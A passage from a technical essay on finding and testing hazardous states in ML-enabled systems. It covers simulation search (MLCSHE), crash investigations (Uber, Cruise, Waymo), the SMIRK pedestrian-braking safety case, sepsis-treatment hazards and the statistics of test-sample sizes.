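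The 99.4% figure is therefore reasonable evidence that a team has not missed a common type of road conflict, but weak evidence that only 0.6% of the machine's risk remains.

### Estimating how much the data have not shown

Driving data from the system's own domain are a better basis for an estimate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds on the Good–Turing method, which estimates the total probability of events that a sample does not contain. In its simplest form, the estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose a team sorts 50,000 recorded scenes into types, and 25 types occur only once. The chance that the next scene belongs to a new type is then about 25 in 50,000, or 1 in 2,000. The paper extends the estimate to types that appear in the data, but too rarely for the team to know how well the model performs on them.

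*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many scenarios a dataset needs before it probably contains every category above a given frequency. A team needs about 30,000 independent scenarios to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, one particular category that makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and it needs more to see every such category.

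Both methods depend on how the team sorts its scenes. If its records do not distinguish a parked car from a car on a trailer, the car on a trailer never counts as a new type. Neither method estimates how dangerous the missing types are, so an analyst cannot convert 1 in 2,000 directly into a crash rate.

*CUBICS*, by Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), uses field data to keep the risk estimate up to date. It divides the operational design domain into situations, updates a component's estimated performance in each situation as data arrive, and weights the results by how often each situation occurs. This corrects wrong estimates for listed situations, but someone still has to notice when a situation is missing from the list.

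A team can also miss a hazardous state even when it has listed every condition that contributes to it. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) models two redundant sensors with both a fault tree and a causal network. The fault tree treats conditions such as dense traffic and hidden objects as independent. In the causal network, dense traffic makes it more likely that something hides the object, so the same traffic can impair both sensors. The estimated chance of missing an object was about 30% more sensitive to hidden objects in the network than in the tree.

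The models' predictions also differed for conditions without dense traffic. The fault tree predicted that the system would never miss an object, while the network predicted that it would still miss objects at more than a quarter of the original rate, partly because the network leaves a few per cent for causes outside the model. Gansch and colleagues invented the data, so the figures don't describe a real car, but they show how a fault tree can produce a zero simply because the analysts listed no other cause.

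### Searching for the hazard boundary in simulation

A program can try combinations of scenario and component behaviour in a simulator, instead of relying on people to imagine them. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presents MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope), a method that looks for the hazard boundary, which separates the combinations that are probably safe from those that are probably unsafe.

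Each point in the search pairs a scenario with a sequence of detector outputs. The program generates these outputs and feeds them to the rest of the vehicle in place of the real detector's. The results therefore apply to any detector used in the same vehicle, and retraining the detector does not invalidate them.

In the experiment, seven values described the scenario, including the shape of the road, the time of day, the weather and the density of pedestrians. The made-up output contained up to two objects. Each object needed 11 values: a label, the times at which it appeared and disappeared, and the four edges of its box at the start and end. The program moved the box in a straight line from its starting position to its final one, because boxes placed separately in each frame jumped around unrealistically.

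This gives 7 + 2 × 11 = 29 values. With only three options for each, there would be about 69 trillion combinations. At the experiment's average of five minutes per simulation, trying them all would take around 650 million years.

### Why the boundary is probabilistic

The same combination does not always have the same result. CARLA, the driving simulator that Sharifi and colleagues used, moves pedestrians at random. Two almost identical detector outputs can also make the vehicle drive differently, because its other neural networks process them. A single safe run is therefore poor evidence that similar runs are safe.

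Sharifi and colleagues instead ask what share of the points in a neighbourhood is unsafe. In their experiment, they counted a region as unsafe if more than 10% of its points were unsafe, so the boundary runs where the share is exactly 10%. They leave the choice of threshold to experts in the application.

To score a point, the program takes all the points it has already simulated within a fixed distance and calculates a confidence interval for the unsafe share. It then measures how far the more distant end of the interval is from 10%:

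**score = max(|upper limit − 0.1|, |lower limit − 0.1|) / 0.9**

A low score means that the point is probably close to the boundary. The formula gives these results for some invented counts:

| Points simulated nearby | Unsafe | 95% interval for the unsafe share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2.8% to 30.1% | 0.223 |
| 200 | 20 | 6.6% to 14.9% | 0.055 |
| 200 | 100 | 43.1% to 56.9% | 0.521 |
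| 20 | 0 | 0% to 16.1% | 0.111 |

The first two neighbourhoods have the same unsafe share, but the second scores better because the program has more evidence about it. This rewards the search for returning to promising places. The last row shows a weakness of the formula, since a neighbourhood with no unsafe points scores better than one where exactly 10% are unsafe.

### How two populations evolve together

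An ordinary genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines parts of the best ones, makes random changes and repeats. If each candidate contains all 29 values, the algorithm has to find a good scenario and a matching detector behaviour at the same time.

MLCSHE uses two populations, one of scenarios and one of detector behaviours. In each generation, it does the following:

1. It pairs each scenario with a few selected behaviours, and each behaviour with a few selected scenarios.
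2. It simulates every new pair and records whether the vehicle broke the safety requirement.
3. It scores the pairs, and gives each scenario and behaviour the score of its best pair.
4. It selects partners for the next generation, namely the best member of each population and some random ones that differ enough from it and from each other.
5. It breeds new scenarios from old scenarios and new behaviours from old behaviours.

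A behaviour such as a box disappearing as the car enters a bend may be harmless on an empty road but dangerous behind a queue of traffic. MLCSHE tries each behaviour in several scenarios and keeps its best score, so a poor score in one scenario does not eliminate it. At the end, it returns all pairs of behaviour and scenario that are close to the boundary and sufficiently different from one another.

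### The experiment with CARLA and Pylot

Sharifi and colleagues tested MLCSHE on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in simulated city traffic. The safety requirement was to stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle in front. They compared MLCSHE with random search and a standard genetic algorithm, and gave each method about 1,300 simulations. They ran each method ten times, which took more than 1,800 hours in total.

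The next table shows the average number of boundary points that each method found, counting only points that differ by at least 20% of the maximum possible distance:

| Highest score that counts as close | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.15 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 82.0 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

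No method could have succeeded at 0.01, because the scoring formula requires a point to have more than 4,000 simulated neighbours for its interval to become that narrow, which is over three times the whole simulation budget. A score of 0.03 takes several hundred neighbours. Only the genetic algorithm reached that score, because it concentrated its simulations in a few places while MLCSHE spread them out.

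The rows for 0.15 and 0.20 need caution because the formula gives a completely safe neighbourhood of 16 or more points a score of 0.111, so both limits can admit points far from the boundary. The 0.10 limit excludes such points, and with it MLCSHE found about three times as many points as the genetic algorithm. At 0.05 it found twice as many, but this difference is not significant at the 1% level that Sharifi and colleagues chose.

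MLCSHE overtook the genetic algorithm within the first fifth of the budget and was still finding new points at the end, after the genetic algorithm had levelled off. The comparison may favour MLCSHE somewhat, because Sharifi and colleagues tuned its settings on two benchmark problems but took the genetic algorithm's settings from the literature.

The experiment supports the claim that two populations find more varied boundary points than one, but it does not show that any analysts had missed those points. Sharifi and colleagues argue that expert methods such as HAZOP cannot cover every interaction, but they did not compare their results with those of a team of analysts studying the same vehicle.

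### What a simulation search can overlook

Some of the made-up behaviours may be impossible for the real detector, which might never report a pedestrian in the sky, for example. Sharifi and colleagues consider this harmless, because the system will never reach that part of the space. That is true if engineers use the boundary for a runtime monitor. In a hazard analysis, however, the search wastes simulations on impossible states, and the analysts then have to sort them out. The number of boundary points also does not measure risk, because one frequent state can matter more than a hundred that never occur.

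The encoding leaves out some behaviours of real detectors. Each object keeps one label and moves in a straight line from its first box to its last, and there are at most two objects. The search therefore cannot reproduce a detector that repeatedly changes its classification of an object, as happened before the Uber crash in Tempe.

MLCSHE also searches only for violations of specified requirements, so it can find unknown ways to reach a known hazard but cannot find a hazard that nobody has identified. In this experiment, a vehicle that ran over a pedestrian would have counted as safe if it kept 1.5 m from the car in front.

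Finally, a simulator contains only what its programmers put into it. Sharifi and colleagues call the violations real because the vehicle's software ran, but it ran only in simulation. Since MLCSHE replaces the detector's output, unrealistic camera images matter less than they would in a test of the detector. But errors in how the simulated vehicle brakes, or how other drivers react, can still shift the boundary. Sharifi and colleagues tested one driving system in one simulator, so results for highways, aircraft or farm machines could differ.

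### Later work on searching and injecting errors

Researchers have since used two cooperating populations to look for other failures. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) evolves scenarios together with small changes to them, and looks for pairs of runs that break a rule about how they should be related. The rule might be that the vehicle must not drive faster after fog is added. This helps where nobody can specify the correct behaviour for a single run. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) also divides the search between cooperating populations.

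Other researchers choose the errors in advance and measure their consequences. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) inserts six kinds of false perception into a simulated vehicle, regardless of which sensor might have caused them, and records collisions and the smallest distance to another vehicle. An engineer can use this method to rank errors that are already on a list, but is less likely to find a new kind of error with it.

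*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes a hazardous state that an analyst could easily miss. In simulated highway driving, the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds and then reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the detector had found the vehicle again, so an analyst who looked only at the moments of missed detection would have missed part of the problem.

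Such a finding is most useful if the team records the circumstances along with the crash. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends linking each failure to the system's state and surroundings, the assumptions between components, and the preceding events. The team can then add a general entry to its analysis, such as "object returns after a gap and the controller has lost its history", instead of repairing one test case. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, by Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2025), discusses using such information for monitoring.

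### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian outside a crosswalk

Accidents reveal hazardous states that both analysis and testing missed. They also raise the question of whether the developers overlooked a state or knew about it and handled it badly.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the vehicle was more than 100 m away and travelling at about 72 km/h. A car braking at 7 m/s² can stop from that speed in about 30 m.

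The hazardous state was that a person was crossing in the vehicle's path and the system could not predict that she would cross because its label for her kept changing. The sources show that the design left out the first part, since the NTSB stated that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). The NTSB named the distracted operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor.

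Uber already knew of a second hazardous state, in which the system recognises an imminent collision too late to avoid it by braking within its limits. In this crash, the system reached that state 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had decided that in such cases the vehicle would not brake hard merely to make the crash less severe, and would rely on the operator to take over. The operator was looking down and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The safeguard for this state was poor, and listing more hazards would not have improved it.

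*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* argues that developers could anticipate many problems that seem unforeseeable. The Tempe crash supports this, even allowing for hindsight. The central strip beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and four signs forbidding pedestrians to cross. But developers could not have learned of the risk from crash records, because no pedestrians had been killed or injured in the area in the previous ten years.

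### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a person underneath

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the car that hit her first. A test of the detector up to that point would have found nothing wrong.

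The error came after the impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the pedestrian fell out of the lidar's view and the software misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact. The robotaxi therefore pulled over instead of stopping where it was, and dragged her about 6 m at up to roughly 12 km/h. It had also miscalculated its position and failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

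In this hazardous state, the vehicle has just hit someone, the person is underneath it, and the software orders it to move. Cruise had at least considered what to do after a collision, because the vehicle had a subsystem to detect collisions and different responses to different kinds of collision. The recall notice that NHTSA quotes covers 950 vehicles and describes the defect as pulling over when the vehicle should remain stationary. Cruise had therefore listed the broader post-collision state but handled it badly. It is unclear whether anyone had listed the case of a person under the vehicle, because the commissioned investigations did not examine Cruise's safety engineering practices.

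An analyst using STPA would ask when the command to pull over could be hazardous, and that one question might have been enough to find the missing case. An obvious answer is "when a person is under or beside the vehicle". The detector's last output contained no person, so it would not help the vehicle recognise that situation.

### School buses, 2025 and 2026: a listed state after a repair

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over a software defect that could make them pass a stopped school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the vehicles slowed down or stopped before passing. This is dangerous because a child may be crossing in front of the bus, where the robotaxi's sensors have a poor view.

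In STPA terms, the vehicle stops applying a correct command too soon. The initial slowing suggests that the software already reacted to buses in some way, but the recall does not show what Waymo's hazard analysis contained or whether a learned component was at fault. Waymo had this state on its list of hazardous states by the time of the recall, if not earlier.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had worked. It said that most of the incidents it identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported that it had updated every affected vehicle. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, and that Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. The investigation is open, and NHTSA has not concluded that the repair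 was inadequate.

If most incidents followed the repair, the team had identified the hazardous state but not all the ways the vehicle could reach it. A recall might remove one cause, such as a wrong rule about when to proceed, but leave another, such as the vehicle losing sight of the stop arm. A team that has written down a hazard should therefore search again for its causes after each repair.

The sources show that the developers had not considered a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but they do not show such an omission for any other state in these three cases. Three cases are too few to estimate how often developers miss a hazardous state, and companies seldom publish the hazard analyses that would show this.

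### Components that a safety rating excludes

A team can also miss states because it never analyses the component that causes them. Under ISO 26262, a team rates each hazard by the severity of the injury (S), the exposure to the dangerous situation (E) and how well people can control the outcome (C). These ratings give the hazard one of four safety integrity levels, from A to D, or "QM" (quality management), which means that the standard requires no safety measures beyond ordinary quality processes.

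In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue that developers often treat QM components as irrelevant to safety and leave them out of further analysis. The authors, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, present this as a common misunderstanding in the industry but give no survey of how common it is.

They argue that a hazard rated QM under ISO 26262, which covers only malfunctions, may still need further evaluation under ISO 21448. ISO 21448 requires that evaluation if the hazard can injure someone and people cannot always control it. A hazard can meet both criteria even if its injuries are of the lowest class and drivers can easily prevent them, although ISO 26262 always rates such a hazard QM, however often the situation occurs.

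The paper's example is a driver assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A learned perception component uses the lane markings and the shape of the road to determine whether the car is inside its operational design domain. If the component wrongly classifies the car as inside that domain, the system switches on, and the driver lets go of the wheel on a road where the car needs manual steering. An analysis of malfunctions may miss this hazard because nothing has broken.

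Abbaspour and colleagues rated the unintended activation as QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. Their separate analysis under ISO 21448 found possible severe injuries (S2) that drivers can normally prevent (C2), a result that requires assessing the remaining risk. For the example, they assumed this risk was too high and added a requirement to confirm the car's location with different kinds of sensing. The example shows that a QM component can contribute to a hazard, but not how large the risk is.

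The QM rating is questionable. In the ISO 26262 table that the paper reproduces, S2 and C2 lead to QM only if exposure is low or very low. With high exposure, the same ratings lead to level B. Many cars spend part of every day on roads that are unsuitable for hands-off driving, so exposure to that situation seems high. The case may therefore show a wrong rating under the older standard as well as a gap between the two standards.

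Either way, a team should not use the rating to decide which learned components to analyse. It can instead trace each component's output to the commands it influences. The component in this example never steers or brakes, but the system uses its output to determine whether the driver is holding the wheel.

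## Choosing tests from the hazard analysis

Engineers can turn each hazardous state on their list into a test. Suppose one entry describes a person in dark clothes who crosses an unlit road in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, while the detector finds them too late for the car to stop. The camera can see the person from 40 metres away, and the controller has to command full braking at least 15 metres before the car reaches them. At ten images a second, the detector has about 18 images to work with. To avoid reacting to phantom pedestrians, the planner waits for five consecutive images with a box before it brakes. Each part of the analysis then decides one part of the test:

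| Part of the analysis | What it decides | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The situation to stage or simulate | A person crosses in front of a car at 50 km/h |
| Triggering condition | The data to collect | Many different people in dark clothes on unlit roads |
| Error pattern | What counts as a failure | No five consecutive detections in the first 18 images |
| Risk limit | The number of trials | About 3,000 approaches without a failure, if the limit is 1 in 1,000 |

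The team cannot tell from a detector's average accuracy whether the car will stop, because the car brakes in time only if the detector finds the person in five consecutive images. A detector that misses every fifth image finds the person in 15 of the 18 images but never in five in a row, so the car never brakes in time. The car always stops if the detector misses the first nine images and then finds the person in the remaining nine, even though it finds the person in only half of the images.

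Averages can also hide poor performance in the cases that matter most. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system's recommendations with clinicians' decisions for 6,928 patients with sepsis, a severe infection that leads to organ failure. The recommendations were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases, where doctors have the most use for advice.

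### From two hazards to SMIRK's requirements

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for a learned component, together with the system's code and data. The system, SMIRK, brakes for pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. They deliberately limited its operational design domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line.

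When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 detector. If the detector classifies the object as a pedestrian and two further checks pass, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

In a workshop, the team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian (ghost braking). The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but also as easier to control because the driver can still brake. A driver can do nothing when the car suddenly brakes hard by itself.

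SMIRK's limits reflect this difference. The detector may miss a pedestrian in up to 7% of images within 50 metres, but may produce a false detection in only 0.1% of images within 80 metres. Engineers who were not involved in developing the model then tested it on separate data, once alone and once with an anomaly detector, a second network that rejects unfamiliar images:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
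|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian found, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrian missed, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row contradicts Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK meets all its requirements. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3% without explaining the change. Under the written limit, the detector passes on its own but fails when combined with the anomaly detector.

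Borg and colleagues took the 93% limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance and used earlier research to set the limits on misses and false detections. They didn't derive any of the limits from a tolerable crash rate, so the tests can show that SMIRK meets its limits, but not how often it would hit someone.

### Which images to test on

The simulator had eight suitable human figures. Borg and colleagues made each one walk or run past a stationary car in 616 ways, varying the speed, direction and distance. To test for ghost braking, they moved five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, across the road in 20 ways each.

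The developers divided the data by human figure, so that no figure appeared in both training and testing. They trained the detector on two men and a woman, and used another man and woman for their own tests. The final tests used a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

The testers also reported results for nine slices, or subsets, of the final test data. They chose the slices to check for known weaknesses of object detectors or to check fairness. The slices included near and distant pedestrians, walkers and runners, men, women and children, and people partly outside the image.

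The detector alone found pedestrians in 97.9% of all images that contained one, but in only 84% of those where the person touched the edge of the image. Only 1,031 of the 208,884 test images were of this kind, so they barely affect the average. The detector missed the pedestrian in 165 of them. It also missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres, so these are probably the same images. If so, every nearby miss involved someone entering or leaving the camera's view, which is how a person stepping into the road first appears.

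The slice for children contained more than 4,000 misses, nearly all of them more than 80 metres away, where a child covers only a few pixels and SMIRK's requirements do not apply. Within 80 metres, SMIRK found children in 99.4% of images, even with the anomaly detector switched on. A team that had looked only at the overall figure for children might have spent its time on those distant misses.

### A safeguard against ghost braking

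A detector reports a pedestrian when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Borg and colleagues set this threshold at 0.448, which kept false detections within the 0.1% limit on images held back from training. For new shapes, false detections exceeded the limit, reaching 0.42% in the developers' tests and 0.21% in the final tests. In the developers' tests, cones caused twice as many false detections as spheres.

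The anomaly detector solved this problem. It compresses the part of the image around the detected object and then reconstructs it. Because the detector was trained on pedestrians, it reconstructs them well and other objects badly, so SMIRK does not brake when the reconstruction differs too much from the original. In the final tests, the detector rejected every cube and pyramid.

It also rejected people. Within 80 metres, the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 210 to 2,972. The slices show who these pedestrians were:

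| Figure in the final tests | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses, probably because he looked too different from the three people in the training data. The anomaly detector was designed to reject unfamiliar objects, and it rejected him even though he was a person. AMLAS requires a log of erroneous behaviour, but SMIRK's log covers only people at the edge of the image and distant children, not the worker.

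The number of rejected images may understate the danger. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, so a single rejection is enough to prevent braking. For this hazard, the testers should count the approaches with at least one rejection. SMIRK braked in all eight approaches to the worker in the system tests, but eight are too few to rule out this hazard.

The definition of a false detection also needs to match the hazard. The tests counted a box as false if it overlapped too little with the correct one, even when it contained part of a pedestrian. About half of the detector's 330 false detections within 80 metres were badly fitting boxes around distant children. Braking for these children would have been correct, not ghost braking. Borg and colleagues found this distinction so confusing for newcomers that they recommend training the whole team in what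 the measures mean.

### Testing the whole system in simulation

Tests on single images cannot show whether the car stops. To test the complete system, Borg and colleagues varied six properties of a scenario, such as the pedestrian's starting point and the car's speed, which gave 2,430 combinations. They chose 25 that together contain every possible pair of values. This method finds failures that depend on one or two properties but can miss those that depend on three.

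SMIRK recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit them at 15.99 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s² from the start would have reduced the impact speed to about 3 m/s, so something other than the detector probably delayed or weakened the braking. Borg and colleagues do not say what. This scenario would have counted as a success in a test of the detector alone.

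The team also ran 13 scenarios with simple shapes, and repeated all the scenarios with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape. This is weak evidence about how it would behave on real roads. A real camera records shadows, posters, bins and animals without anyone planning it, and a detector trained on those images learns that these things are not pedestrians. SMIRK's simulated training data contained almost no such examples. Only 0.23% of the images showed a cylinder, yet these proved essential for teaching the detector to tell people from shapes. Borg and colleagues consider how to specify such examples for simulated data an open question.

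The simulated radar was similarly limited. It gave all pedestrians the same signature and all shapes the same simpler one, so the system tests might have turned out differently with realistic signals.

Another lesson from Borg and colleagues concerns the score that developers use to choose among trained models. By default, YOLOv5 gives 90% of the weight to an average over ten increasingly strict standards for how well a box must fit, and 10% to the loosest standard. Borg and colleagues used only the loosest, because a simple score is easier to explain in a safety case. It also suits the hazard, since detecting the person matters more for emergency braking than fitting a tight box. But the score gives no extra weight to children or to people at the edge of the image. A team could add such weights, but would then have to agree on how many misses of one kind are as bad as one miss of another.

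### Unsafe doses in sepsis treatment

Clinicians can define hazardous states too, even where they disagree about the best treatment. The AI Clinician is a research system for treating sepsis. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. For every four-hour period, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment.

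Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, asked which of its recommendations could be dangerous. Since it controls two treatments and can give too much or too little of each, expert clinicians defined four hazardous choices. Festor and colleagues then counted how often human clinicians had made these choices in 984,269 recorded decisions:

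| Hazardous choice | Decisions where it was possible | Clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure, high pressure in the central veins and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

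Each entry has precise limits. In the first row, low blood pressure means a mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg, and little fluid means at most 20 ml an hour. Because doctors have no agreed limits for low and high blood pressure, Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of values. The model made significantly fewer hazardous choices than clinicians in all but the third of the four situations. The difference was not significant in that situation, which was by far the rarest.

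Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice, a value they found by trial and error. The original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days, so it did not directly penalize dangerous doses.

| | Hazardous choices | Compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | |
| Original model | 20,079 | 6% fewer |
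| Retrained model | 18,929 | 12% fewer |

The retrained model recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, perhaps to treat low blood pressure that the original would have left untreated. Its estimated overall value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original model and 0 for the clinicians. Some of the drop from the original is unavoidable, because the penalties count against the score. But a hospital that compared only the overall values would choose the original model, which makes more hazardous choices.

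Retraining made the model safer, as Festor and colleagues conclude, but only slightly. Hazardous choices make up just 1.9% of its recommendations because most patients are not at risk of any of the four hazards. The retrained model still makes a hazardous choice in about one in eight cases where one is possible. These counts come from the same records the model trained on, so they do not show how it would perform on new patients. All four hazard definitions use only doses and measurements the system already has, so an ordinary program could flag every recommendation that meets one before a doctor sees it.

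Some of the choices may not have been mistakes. Festor and colleagues note that doctors sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately after a brain haemorrhage, and that the records probably include dying patients whose doctors chose not to treat their low blood pressure. Doctors can agree on clearer cases. In a pilot for *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, which used six simulated patients, doctors agreed with the researchers' ratings of AI advice as safe or unsafe 93% of the time.

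A test of the model also leaves out the doctor who receives its advice. In an experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, 228 American critical care physicians decided on treatment in six complex cases where the AI's advice was often poor. Those who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. Testers therefore need to try a system that advises people with people as well as on records.

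### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability that a test shows no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a lucky result has a probability of only 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

If a component completes n independent trials without a failure, and each trial has the same failure probability p, a team can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. After 300 trials with no failure, the team can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 1%.

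The lane-keeping example had a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. To show directly that the system meets this limit, a manufacturer would need about 300 million hours without a failure, which would take a thousand cars 34 years of driving day and night. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours, and a software update that changed the car's behaviour would, strictly speaking, restart the count of hours.

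The formula also shows that a small test can establish little. SMIRK completed 26 runs with simple shapes and never braked. Even if the runs had been a random sample of everything it might meet, SMIRK could still brake for about one harmless object in nine.

The trials must also be independent, so the real sample is often much smaller than it looks. SMIRK's final test data contain 208,884 images, but the pedestrians in them come from 1,848 simulated movements of three human figures. That is a sample of three for testing whether the detector can detect people of a new appearance. Even if it passed with three randomly chosen figures, it could still fail on as many as 63% of figures.

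### Testing the parts instead of the whole

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW reduced this burden for its first Level 3 system, the Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. The framework guided the system's development and supported its regulatory approval. The paper's example numbers are illustrative and do not describe the real car.

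In the main example, another vehicle has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the car's path. Werling and colleagues allow one death per billion hours from this scenario. They assume that the car meets such a vehicle once every 50 hours, and that one collision in ten is fatal. The tolerable probability of a collision in each encounter is therefore:

**10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷**

The team would need to stage about two million encounters on a test track without a failure to show this, which is impractical. Werling and colleagues therefore divide the task among a camera, a radar and a lidar. The car brakes if at least two of the three request it, so one sensor can miss the vehicle without causing a crash. If the sensors fail independently and equally often, each can miss about 4 in 10,000 vehicles, because the probability that two miss the same one is then about 3 × 0.0004², or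 5 × 10⁻⁷.

| What the team tests | Trials without a failure | Assumptions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per hour of driving | 1 billion hours | Test drives resemble normal use |
| Collisions per encounter | 2 million encounters | The encounter rate and share of fatal collisions are correct, and staged encounters resemble real ones |
| Misses by each sensor | About 2,450 encounters | The sensors fail independently, and the rest of the system works |

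These figures use the estimate that Werling and colleagues prefer, (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), which averages over all the failure probabilities that fit the data. It is less strict than the 95% bound, because after a test without failures there is a 37% chance that the true probability is higher than the estimate. A team that wants 95% confidence needs three times as many trials in every row.

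The last row is attractive because one set of a few thousand encounters can test all three sensors at once, but it also relies on the most doubtful assumption. Werling and colleagues themselves point out that radar and lidar both have difficulty separating stationary objects from the background, and the vehicle in this scenario is stationary. If one such vehicle in 10,000 were invisible to both, the car would crash at least 200 times as often as the limit allows. A test with 2,450 encounters would have only about a one-in-five chance of including an invisible vehicle, so it would probably support the calculation even though the calculation was wrong.

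Developers using the framework therefore try to make the sensors' failures as independent as possible by training the three channels on separate data. To account for the dependence that remains, the team measures each sensor's performance in the specific scenario, so that a general weakness with stationary objects shows up in all three figures. Analysts then connect the sensors to shared influences in a Bayesian network. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and lengthens its stopping distance. Analysts who treated these effects as unrelated would underestimate how often they coincide.

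### How BMW combined tests and statistics

Not every hazardous state needs a test. Werling and colleagues consider a tree that falls between the car and the vehicle in front. They estimate that this happens about 6 times in a billion hours and assume that one case in ten leads to severe injury. Even if the car never reacted, the added risk would be less than half a percent of the risk that human drivers cause in the same traffic, so they accept it. They recommend leaving out a proposed automatic lane change because it would need unrealistically good sensors.

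For the remaining scenarios, engineers first have to find out which conditions affect the sensors. Testing combinations of conditions can reveal effects that changing one condition at a time misses. In an example with artificial data, a team tests how four conditions affect the distance at which a sensor detects the blocking vehicle: the vehicle's sideways position, its angle, the car's own speed and rain. After 100 runs in which it changes one condition at a time, the team concludes that the angle does not matter. When it tests all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each, it finds that the angle matters a great deal.

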